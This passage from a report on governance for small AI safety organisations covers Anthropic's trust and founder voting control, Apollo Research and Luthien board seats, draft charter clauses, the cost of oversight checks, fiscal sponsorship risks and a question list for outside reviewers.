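The right to elect a majority of the board doesn't help if a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust hadn't replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell) and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break most ties. So for at least five months, he and the other two directors chosen by shareholders could win most votes if they agreed.

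The trust also has limited control over particular decisions. The same charter entitled it to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so that it could try to stop those actions through its directors. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that gives the board the decision on whether to release a dangerous model.

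#### The trust after the listing

Before Anthropic went public in November 2026, it asked shareholders to give the seven co-founders collective voting control, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. Ordinary and preferred shareholders had elected the three directors whom the trust didn't choose. Now a company owned by the founders holds one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of those three directors.

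Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at Anthropic for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The trust's share has no expiry date, so investors alone can't easily push the trust aside, though the founders have two possible ways to do so.

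One way is through an employee vote. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a rule for one designated seat of the trust's four. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. Co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the staff sided with the founders, the trust could freely choose only three of the seven directors. The staff would also have a lot of money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each.

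The other way is to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, they can dissolve the trust without any other shareholder's vote. Once the founders' control ends, ordinary shareholders can dissolve it with an 85% vote.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control in a dispute over safety. The trust is therefore a much stronger check on outside investors than on united founders with loyal staff. In a small lab, the founders are usually the people who most need to be restrained.

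### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 to become a public benefit corporation and raised money from investors. It reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for "mission directors" (Apollo Research, 2026). These directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

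Tying the number of mission directors to the size of the board is a simple way to stop new appointments from diluting their vote. But mission directors will make up one-third of the board at either size, so the other directors can always outvote them. Apollo's announcement doesn't explain who appoints mission directors or who can dismiss them. If the founders or investors can do both, they could replace a mission director who caused trouble. Apollo says it is still working on other governance mechanisms.

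Apollo also had to deal with its nonprofit's assets. A charity can't simply give its research to a company its former leaders own, because donors paid for it. Apollo had an outside firm value the intellectual property and bought it at that price. If the example group did the same, its outside directors should hire the valuer and approve the sale, because the chief executive would be on both sides of the deal.

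The new company is building tools to monitor AI agents and plans to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. Some of these customers could be companies whose models Apollo evaluates. Apollo keeps the product team separate from research, and philanthropists still pay for part of its research and governance. These arrangements should help, but investors will notice if a harsh evaluation drives away a large customer.

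Luthien, a much smaller group with two founders, also moved from a nonprofit to a PBC. It wanted to join a startup programme that accepted only for-profit companies, and it found that grants moved more slowly than the market. Its charter lets an outside body, called a Mission Guardian Entity, elect one director. The founders have put off the first appointment to the seat and set no deadline for it.

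Each of the founders' shares carries seven votes. If everyone else's shares carry one, the founders hold a majority of the votes as long as they own more than 12.5% of the company. Luthien describes this as protection for the mission in early funding rounds, and it does protect the mission from investors, but nothing in the share structure protects it from the founders until someone fills the outside seat. Both founders have signed pledges to uphold the mission, but those pledges are a weak check if the founders also decide whether they have kept them.

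### Clauses to write before raising money

Founders can most easily add safeguards before they have investors to persuade. Suppose the example group has become a company with 20 staff and a board of five. The founders elect two directors, investors elect one, and three outsiders who own no shares in the company elect two. The founding documents could include these terms:

1. **Outside seats.** The three outsiders jointly hold a special share with no economic value, which elects and removes two directors. Both directors must meet the strict test for an outside director. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, a named nonprofit with no ties to the company fills it.
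2. **A reserved safety matter.** The company needs the consent of both outside directors to release a system that has failed its own safety tests, or to weaken those tests. They have ten working days to answer. If a seat is empty, the decision waits.
3. **Information.** Every director receives safety test results and incident reports when senior managers do, two weeks' notice of any major release, and a yearly list of the founders' outside interests. The outside directors can speak to any employee and spend up to $15,000 a year on their own lawyer.
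4. **Retaliation.** Nobody loses a job, pay or vested shares for raising a concern in good faith with a director, the ombudsperson or a regulator. No leaving agreement stops anyone from reporting misconduct.
5. **Survival.** No new class of shares, merger or change to the charter can weaken these terms unless the holders of the special share agree.

On this board, the investors' director and the two outsiders can together dismiss a founder who is chief executive. The founders and the investors' director can outvote the outsiders on any matter that isn't reserved. Giving the founders' shares extra votes wouldn't change this, because those shares still elect only two directors.

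The first, second and last terms belong in the charter, which binds future shareholders. The fifth should mention mergers, because otherwise a merger can replace the charter without a separate vote. Directors already have a legal right to inspect a company's records, but they have to know what to ask for, so the third term makes managers send the most important information unprompted. The company should repeat the ban on retaliation in employment contracts and share agreements, where staff can enforce it themselves. Vested shares need a specific mention because OpenAI used to make departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking their vested equity. It dropped the practice in 2024 after public criticism.

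Even well-drafted terms may be lost if the company runs short of cash. Fan and Nguyen describe how new investors in a struggling startup may demand control of the board. The outsiders could refuse, but the company might then close. The fifth term gives the outsiders a say in the rescue, and they could perhaps keep the second and third terms by giving up one of their seats.

#### What the clauses would cost

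Lawyers' hourly rates vary widely, so these figures are illustrative. They assume $600 for a lawyer and $100 for directors and the holders of the special share.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PBC incorporation | 5 hours | $3,000 |
| Drafting the five terms | 25 hours | $15,000 |
| Negotiating them in a funding round | 15 hours | $9,000 |
| Two outside directors | 2 × 24 hours | $4,800 a year |
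| Three holders of the special share | 3 × 10 hours | $3,000 a year |

A first year with one funding round would cost $34,800. If the company spends $250,000 per employee, as the example group does, that is 0.7% of its $5 million budget. A later year without a funding round would cost $7,800, plus whatever the outside directors spend on their lawyer. The company often pays the lead investor's legal fees too, and unusual terms increase those fees.

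A small lab can therefore afford a simple version of Anthropic's trust. Three individuals or an unconnected nonprofit can hold the special share under a short published agreement, so the lab doesn't need a separate trust with its own lawyers. Finding three suitable people may be harder than paying them. Publishing the agreement costs almost nothing and would let staff and customers see how the outsiders' power could end. Anthropic's trust agreement was still private in early October 2026, as loops complained.

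#### Investors' objections

Investors' first objection will probably be that the outsiders could block a sale or a later funding round. The company can answer by keeping the list of reserved matters short and setting a deadline for decisions. Investors would find a veto over anything "unsafe" much harder to accept, because nobody could predict what it would cover.

Investors may also dislike giving board seats to people who lose nothing if the company fails. This concern is fair because an outsider could be careless with other people's money. The founders could let the lead investor interview candidates and reject one, with written reasons, but not choose the replacement.

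A third objection is that later investors will walk away. Apollo announced its mission seats together with a funding round that had more willing investors than it needed, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering with the trust in place. But Apollo looked for investors who supported its mission, and many people badly wanted to own Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies that went public with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. But strong companies may find it easier to insist on unusual terms, and unequal votes usually empower founders rather than outsiders, so these figures won't reassure someone investing in an unproven lab.

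If an investor still refuses, the founders could accept a shorter deadline for safety decisions or give the outsiders a smaller legal budget. They should keep the information clause, which takes nothing from the investor and gives the investor's director the same reports.

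## Choosing a set of checks by size, cost and order of adoption

Adopting all of these checks in one month would take nearly all of a founder's time. The table shows the money and time a package of checks would take for three American nonprofits: one with three staff and $500,000 a year, the example group, and one with 40 staff and $10 million a year. Each cell gives the yearly cash cost, then, in brackets, staff hours followed by outside directors' hours.

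| Check | Three staff, $500,000 | Example group, $2 million | 40 staff, $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | $2,400 (20 + 24) | $7,200 (60 + 72) | $18,000 (240 + 180) |
| Directors' insurance | $2,000 (2 + 0) | $4,000 (2 + 0) | $12,000 (4 + 0) |
| Map of ties and conflict rules | $200 (6 + 2) | $400 (12 + 4) | $800 (40 + 8) |
| Panel for conflicted decisions | None | $1,000 (3 + 1) | $2,000 (6 + 2) |
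| Payment controls | $5,400 (18 + 6) | $600 (6 + 6) | $1,200 (12 + 12) |
| Outside check of the accounts | $4,600 (15 + 1) | $15,300 (40 + 3) | $25,800 (100 + 8) |
| Someone for staff to talk to | $1,000 (3 + 10) | $2,500 (2 + 1) | $12,200 (10 + 2) |
| Strategy review | $1,300 (5 + 1) | $6,500 (30 + 5) | $13,000 (60 + 10) |
| Named outsider and consent log | None | $1,400 (2 + 4) | $3,000 (6 + 10) |
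| **Total** | **$16,900 (69 + 44)** | **$38,900 (157 + 96)** | **$88,000 (478 + 232)** |
| Share of budget, cash only | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of budget with staff time | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.5% |

The totals rest on these assumptions:

- **Directors.** The groups have two, three and five outside directors, who give 12, 24 and 36 hours a year each to ordinary board work. Every director's hour costs $100, including hours spent on the other checks.
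- **Accounts.** The smallest group buys a $4,500 review, and the others buy audits at $15,000 and $25,000. Only the smallest counts a bookkeeper, at $400 a month, because the others would employ one anyway.
- **Staff concerns.** The smallest group relies on an outside director. The example group shares an ombudsperson for $2,400, and the largest pays its own for 60 hours at $200.
- **Strategy.** Reviewers charge $150 an hour for two, ten or twenty days every second year. The table shows half of each bill.
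- **Panels and outsiders.** The panel hears one case a year at the example group and two at the largest, at $900 each. The named outsider works 10 or 20 hours at $100.
- **Staff time.** An hour costs $83 at the smallest group and $125 at the others, which is each group's budget divided by its staff and by 2,000 hours a year.

The insurance premiums and most of the hours are guesses. The largest group's 240 staff hours of board work come from the higher of the two estimates that Wise and Gooen collected from organisations of that size. One-off costs are extra. Five hours with a lawyer at $600 an hour would add $3,000, and the $15,000 set aside for an investigation would be spent only if one is needed.

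Small groups pay a much larger share of their budgets because an accountant or a board costs almost as much for three people as for eight. If the smallest group's directors serve unpaid and the law lets it postpone the review, its cash cost falls to $8,000, or 1.6% of its budget. It should keep the bookkeeper and the director's monthly check of the bank statements.

### What to adopt first

Checks are easier and cheaper to set up before a crisis. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) describes how the group clarified the legal relationship between its British and American charities after FTX collapsed. He thinks it should have done so long before. Lawyers charged more to work quickly, and few people wanted to write policies while a regulator was investigating.

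A new group could follow this order:

1. **First month.** Require two people for every payment, and send the bank statements to a director. Draw the map of ties, adopt the one-page conflict rules and list the acts that need an outsider's consent. Tell staff which outside director they can call. A group without one should ask an unconnected person to fill in.
2. **First year.** Recruit at least two outside directors, or three for a board of five, and insure them before they start. Let them hire the accountant, appoint the ombudsperson, name the panel and appraise the chief executive.
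3. **Third year.** Commission the first full strategy review, since there are now results to examine. Build the reserve to at least three months' spending, and replace any director who has stopped asking questions.

Some events should bring later steps forward:

| Event | What to do at once |
|---|---|
| Staff or income doubles within a year | Commission an audit, hire someone with finance experience, and add director hours before spending the new money |
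| Founders fall out | Check that no founder can move money alone, and have the outside directors take over the dispute |
| One donor starts to provide over half of income | Redraw the map, look into the donor's background, and negotiate an exit grant before signing |
| Work begins on dangerous information | Start the consent log, name a technical adviser, and have a conduct reviewer read the plan first |

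Effective Ventures grew faster than its oversight. Robinson writes that its systems suited a much smaller organisation, yet by late 2022 it housed about a dozen projects with tens of millions of dollars more. Its only in-house lawyer had started that July, and she covered every project operating in Britain. Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid.

It now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that such a check would have exposed the fraud at FTX, because the screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports. A background check is still worth an afternoon's work, but it can't replace a reserve.

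### Fiscal sponsors and shared back offices

A group can also buy several checks at once from a fiscal sponsor. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two common arrangements. In comprehensive sponsorship, or Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the staff, owns the assets and has the final say. In Model C, the sponsor receives donations and passes them to the project as grants, while the project runs itself. A group that wants oversight needs Model A, because a Model C sponsor mainly checks that the money went to charitable purposes.

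Fiscal sponsors most often charge 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, according to Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*, which covers 376 sponsors. Ashgro's *FAQs* give the same range for its AI safety projects. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7% of spending, with a minimum spend of $100,000 a year. Among general sponsors, Tides charges 9%, or 15% on government money, and Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* lists 8% plus $29 a month for Model A.

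At a 7% fee, the three-person group would pay $35,000 a year. The sponsor would replace its bookkeeper, accounts review and insurance, which together cost $11,300. The other $23,700 would buy payroll, tax filings and legal help, which is good value if this work would otherwise take an employee more than about three-quarters of a day a week. At the same rate, the example group would pay $140,000. If its income reached about $3.6 million, the fee would equal the full cost of one of its employees, so a growing group will eventually do better with its own staff. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by an employee of a sponsor, also argues that larger organisations gain less.

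Rethink Priorities sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI, with forecast spending of $6.45 million. Its operations department also serves IAPS, according to IAPS's *Governance*. *Founder Toolkit*, a web page last updated in March 2026, lists other sponsors open to AI safety groups, including SparkWell and the Players Philanthropy Fund.

A group that already has its own charity can share a back office instead. If five groups the size of the example group split the $250,000 annual cost of one finance and personnel officer, each would pay $50,000 for one day of work a week. The officer would also notice if one group's expense claims looked unusual compared with the others'.

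#### Does outsourcing make theft more likely?

Harris and colleagues found more diversions at charities that outsourced their management, but the finding doesn't apply directly to either arrangement. A sponsored project under Model A is legally part of its sponsor and files no separate tax return, so it would not appear in their data as a charity with outside managers. A shared officer who only keeps the books and runs payroll doesn't count as outsourced management. Both arrangements still carry the risk that likely explains the finding, which is that when someone far away handles the money, each side can assume the other is watching it. The group should therefore keep its own decisions on hiring and budgets as far as the sponsor allows, and one of its directors or advisers should read the transactions every month.

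Some sponsors have lost money that belonged to the groups they sponsored. The San Francisco Parks Alliance admitted to spending at least $3.8 million of restricted money on its own running costs, according to KQED's *SF Parks Alliance to Shut Down Amid Misspending Scandal*. It sponsored about 80 community groups, which say they lost more than $1.7 million. KQED's *How a Trusted SF Nonprofit Unraveled and Took Millions With It* (2025) quotes a former manager who warned the alliance's leaders in 2017 that it was mixing the groups' money with its own. WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’* reported that 24 groups in Philadelphia lost $426,081 when another sponsor's programme collapsed. That sponsor had been covering some projects' shortfalls with other projects' money.

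Such collapses are rare, but thin reserves are fairly common. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 sponsors and found that 22% had less than a month's cash. About a quarter of those that answered the question didn't give projects a report comparing spending with the budget, and 74% gave projects no part in governance. The survey went to nearly 700 organisations, so the sponsors that answered may not be typical.

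Before signing with a sponsor, a group should read its audited accounts and ask how many months of cash it holds, excluding its projects' money. The contract should require a separate ledger for the project and a monthly report, and specify how staff, money and research would transfer if the project leaves. Northeastern University School of Law advises settling these exit terms early. *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)* warns that a project's costs rise once it becomes independent and has to pay for its own board, insurance and bookkeeping.

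Even a sound sponsor may pay little attention to any one project. Effective Ventures' directors gave more time than most nonprofit directors do, but Robinson thinks each project still got too little. A commenter on *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking*, whose project had a sponsor, said that sponsorship ensures a minimum standard of operations but doesn't help much with strategy. The three-person group would therefore still need its conflict rules, strategy review and two outside advisers who can take a concern to the sponsor's board.

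### Objections from people who want to get on with the work

The example group's package costs about $58,500 a year, counting staff time, and that money could go to research instead. If a scandal would cost the group one year of its main funder's support, or $1.6 million, the package pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a scandal by at least 3.7 percentage points. If the group would lose three years of support, the figure falls to 1.2 points. Nobody has shown that these checks reduce the risk by that much, and a director who thinks the risk is already tiny could reasonably adopt fewer of them. However, the calculation leaves out harm to staff, to the public and to other groups that share the same reputation. Effective Ventures, a far larger organisation, spent over $750,000 on legal fees for its investigation into its ties with FTX and related work. The first month's steps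 cost so little that they are easy to justify on almost any estimate.

**Rules slow down groups that must move fast.** *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking* describes a project leader who wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue. Someone at Effective Ventures, the project's sponsor, said no, and the leader soon gave up. The leader later wondered whether some of the comments were better left unpublished. Much of this delay arose because a dozen projects shared one legal entity, and each could expose the others to a lawsuit. A single group with a short list of restricted acts and a three-day deadline should lose much less time. Clear authority can also speed up decisions. When Effective Ventures hired two chief executives, it cut the number of people making joint decisions from seven to two.

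The objection is partly right. An evaluator investigating a live incident may have only hours to decide whether to publish a warning, and the outside director whose consent is needed may be asleep. The group can agree in advance which warnings staff may send without asking, but it will still sometimes wait for consent when it shouldn't.

**A written policy can have little effect.** Before FTX collapsed, Effective Ventures had written policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and checking donors. Robinson reports that the board seldom discussed conflicts, that some employees may not have known about the whistleblowing policy, and that he can't tell how much effort went into researching donors. Wise and Gooen warn that a weak conflict policy may lead people to disclose their ties without changing any decision. A group that adopts rules and ignores them could be worse off than one with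 none, because its funders will stop checking for problems.

Repeating a check seems to help. After Effective Ventures' boards began asking about conflicts at every vote, one long-serving director said that members felt more comfortable suggesting that a colleague step out. Robinson now worries slightly about directors stepping out so often that the board loses useful advice and votes.

**Outsiders may dilute the mission.** Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely could steer a group towards safer, duller work. Outsiders may also know too little about the field. After a long search, Effective Ventures couldn't find a new American chief executive who understood its trade-offs well enough. The law binds directors to the charity's purposes, and the bylaws can require the named outsider's agreement to change those purposes. A group can also copy Effective Ventures' practice of telling project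 leaders who the finalists for a board seat are and inviting objections. But three outsiders on a board of five can still reject a plan that would have worked. A founder who wants a board that can stop bad plans has to accept that risk, and no study measures how often good plans are rejected.

Disagreement about such trade-offs is normal. Wise and colleagues spent months looking at reforms in effective altruism and found few that were clearly good. For many ideas, some thoughtful people saw promise and others expected more harm than good.

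### What funders can do

A small group is more likely to buy checks if they don't compete with salaries for funding. The foundation behind the example group could add the $38,900 to its $1.2 million grant, an increase of 3.2%. It should pay this as a separate sum and require the group to return whatever it doesn't spend on checks, so that a chief executive can't cancel the ombudsperson and use the savings to hire a research assistant.

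Wise and Gooen collected two related ideas for funders. One is to offer small, easy-to-get grants for specific tasks, such as a lawyer's first review of a group's policies. The other is to fund a promising group despite its weak operations, suggest advisers, and say that the funder will ask about progress at renewal. This gives a new group time to improve, whereas a strict entry test would mostly reward applicants who can already afford an operations manager.

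At renewal, the foundation could ask for the dates of the last audit and strategy review, the number of outside directors, and an example of a decision that a check changed. It should let the group's outside directors choose the directors, auditor, ombudsperson and reviewers. Otherwise, a funder that can already threaten the group's budget would also control the people who might resist it. If the group has no outside directors yet, a neutral body such as a state association of nonprofits could make these choices.

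Funders could also support services that no single group would build. The EA Good Governance Project, which volunteers launched in October 2022, runs a directory of people willing to join the boards of effective altruism organisations. In *Update from the EA Good Governance Project*, Grayden (2023) reported that the project had attracted 60 candidates in four months, using about £300 and 30 to 50 hours. Five organisations had asked for candidates' contact details, but he knew of no appointments. The Good Governance Project (2024) reported that by August 2024 the directory had 159 candidates and 28 organisations had asked for details. At least three had appointed trustees they found there. Stephen Robcraft then took over the project, working about a day a week, and it began offering organisations free help with recruiting.

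Three known successes in nearly two years is a modest result, though boards rarely have vacancies and the project cost very little. Grayden also pointed out that some organisations might have found the same people anyway. The main drawback for an AI safety group is that most candidates probably come from effective altruism, so the group should also advertise more widely.

### A one-page test for outsiders

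A funder, job applicant or journalist can learn a lot in an hour by asking for names, dates and documents instead of policies.

| Ask | Worry if |
|---|---|
| When did someone last tell the chief executive no, and what happened next? | Nobody can think of a case from the past year |
| Which directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive without losing a friend, a job or a grant? | They are too few to win the vote |
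| Who besides the staff saw last month's bank statement? | Nobody did, or the chief executive forwarded it |
| Who chose the accountant, and when did a director last speak to her alone? | The chief executive chose her and sits in on every call |
| Who last stepped out of a decision because of a conflict? | The minutes record no case, though everyone knows everyone |
| Whom would the newest employee call about the chief executive? | The employee doesn't know, or names the chief executive's friend |
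| Which outsider last criticised the plan, and what changed? | The critic was a friend, or nothing changed and nobody wrote down why |
| Can someone produce the data behind one figure in the latest grant report by tomorrow? | Only the chief executive has it |
| How many months could the group last without its main funder? | The answer counts two funders that share a donor as separate |
| Which check did the group last cancel or postpone, and who decided? | The person whom the check was meant to restrain |

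The outsider should choose the figure from the grant report and speak to the newest employee alone, because prepared answers reveal little. A single bad answer may have a good explanation. For example, a careful chief executive may rarely propose anything the directors should reject. In that case, the directors should at least be able to describe a plan they changed.

The example group would fail the second question today because dismissing the chief executive takes three votes, and only Director E is clearly free to cast one.
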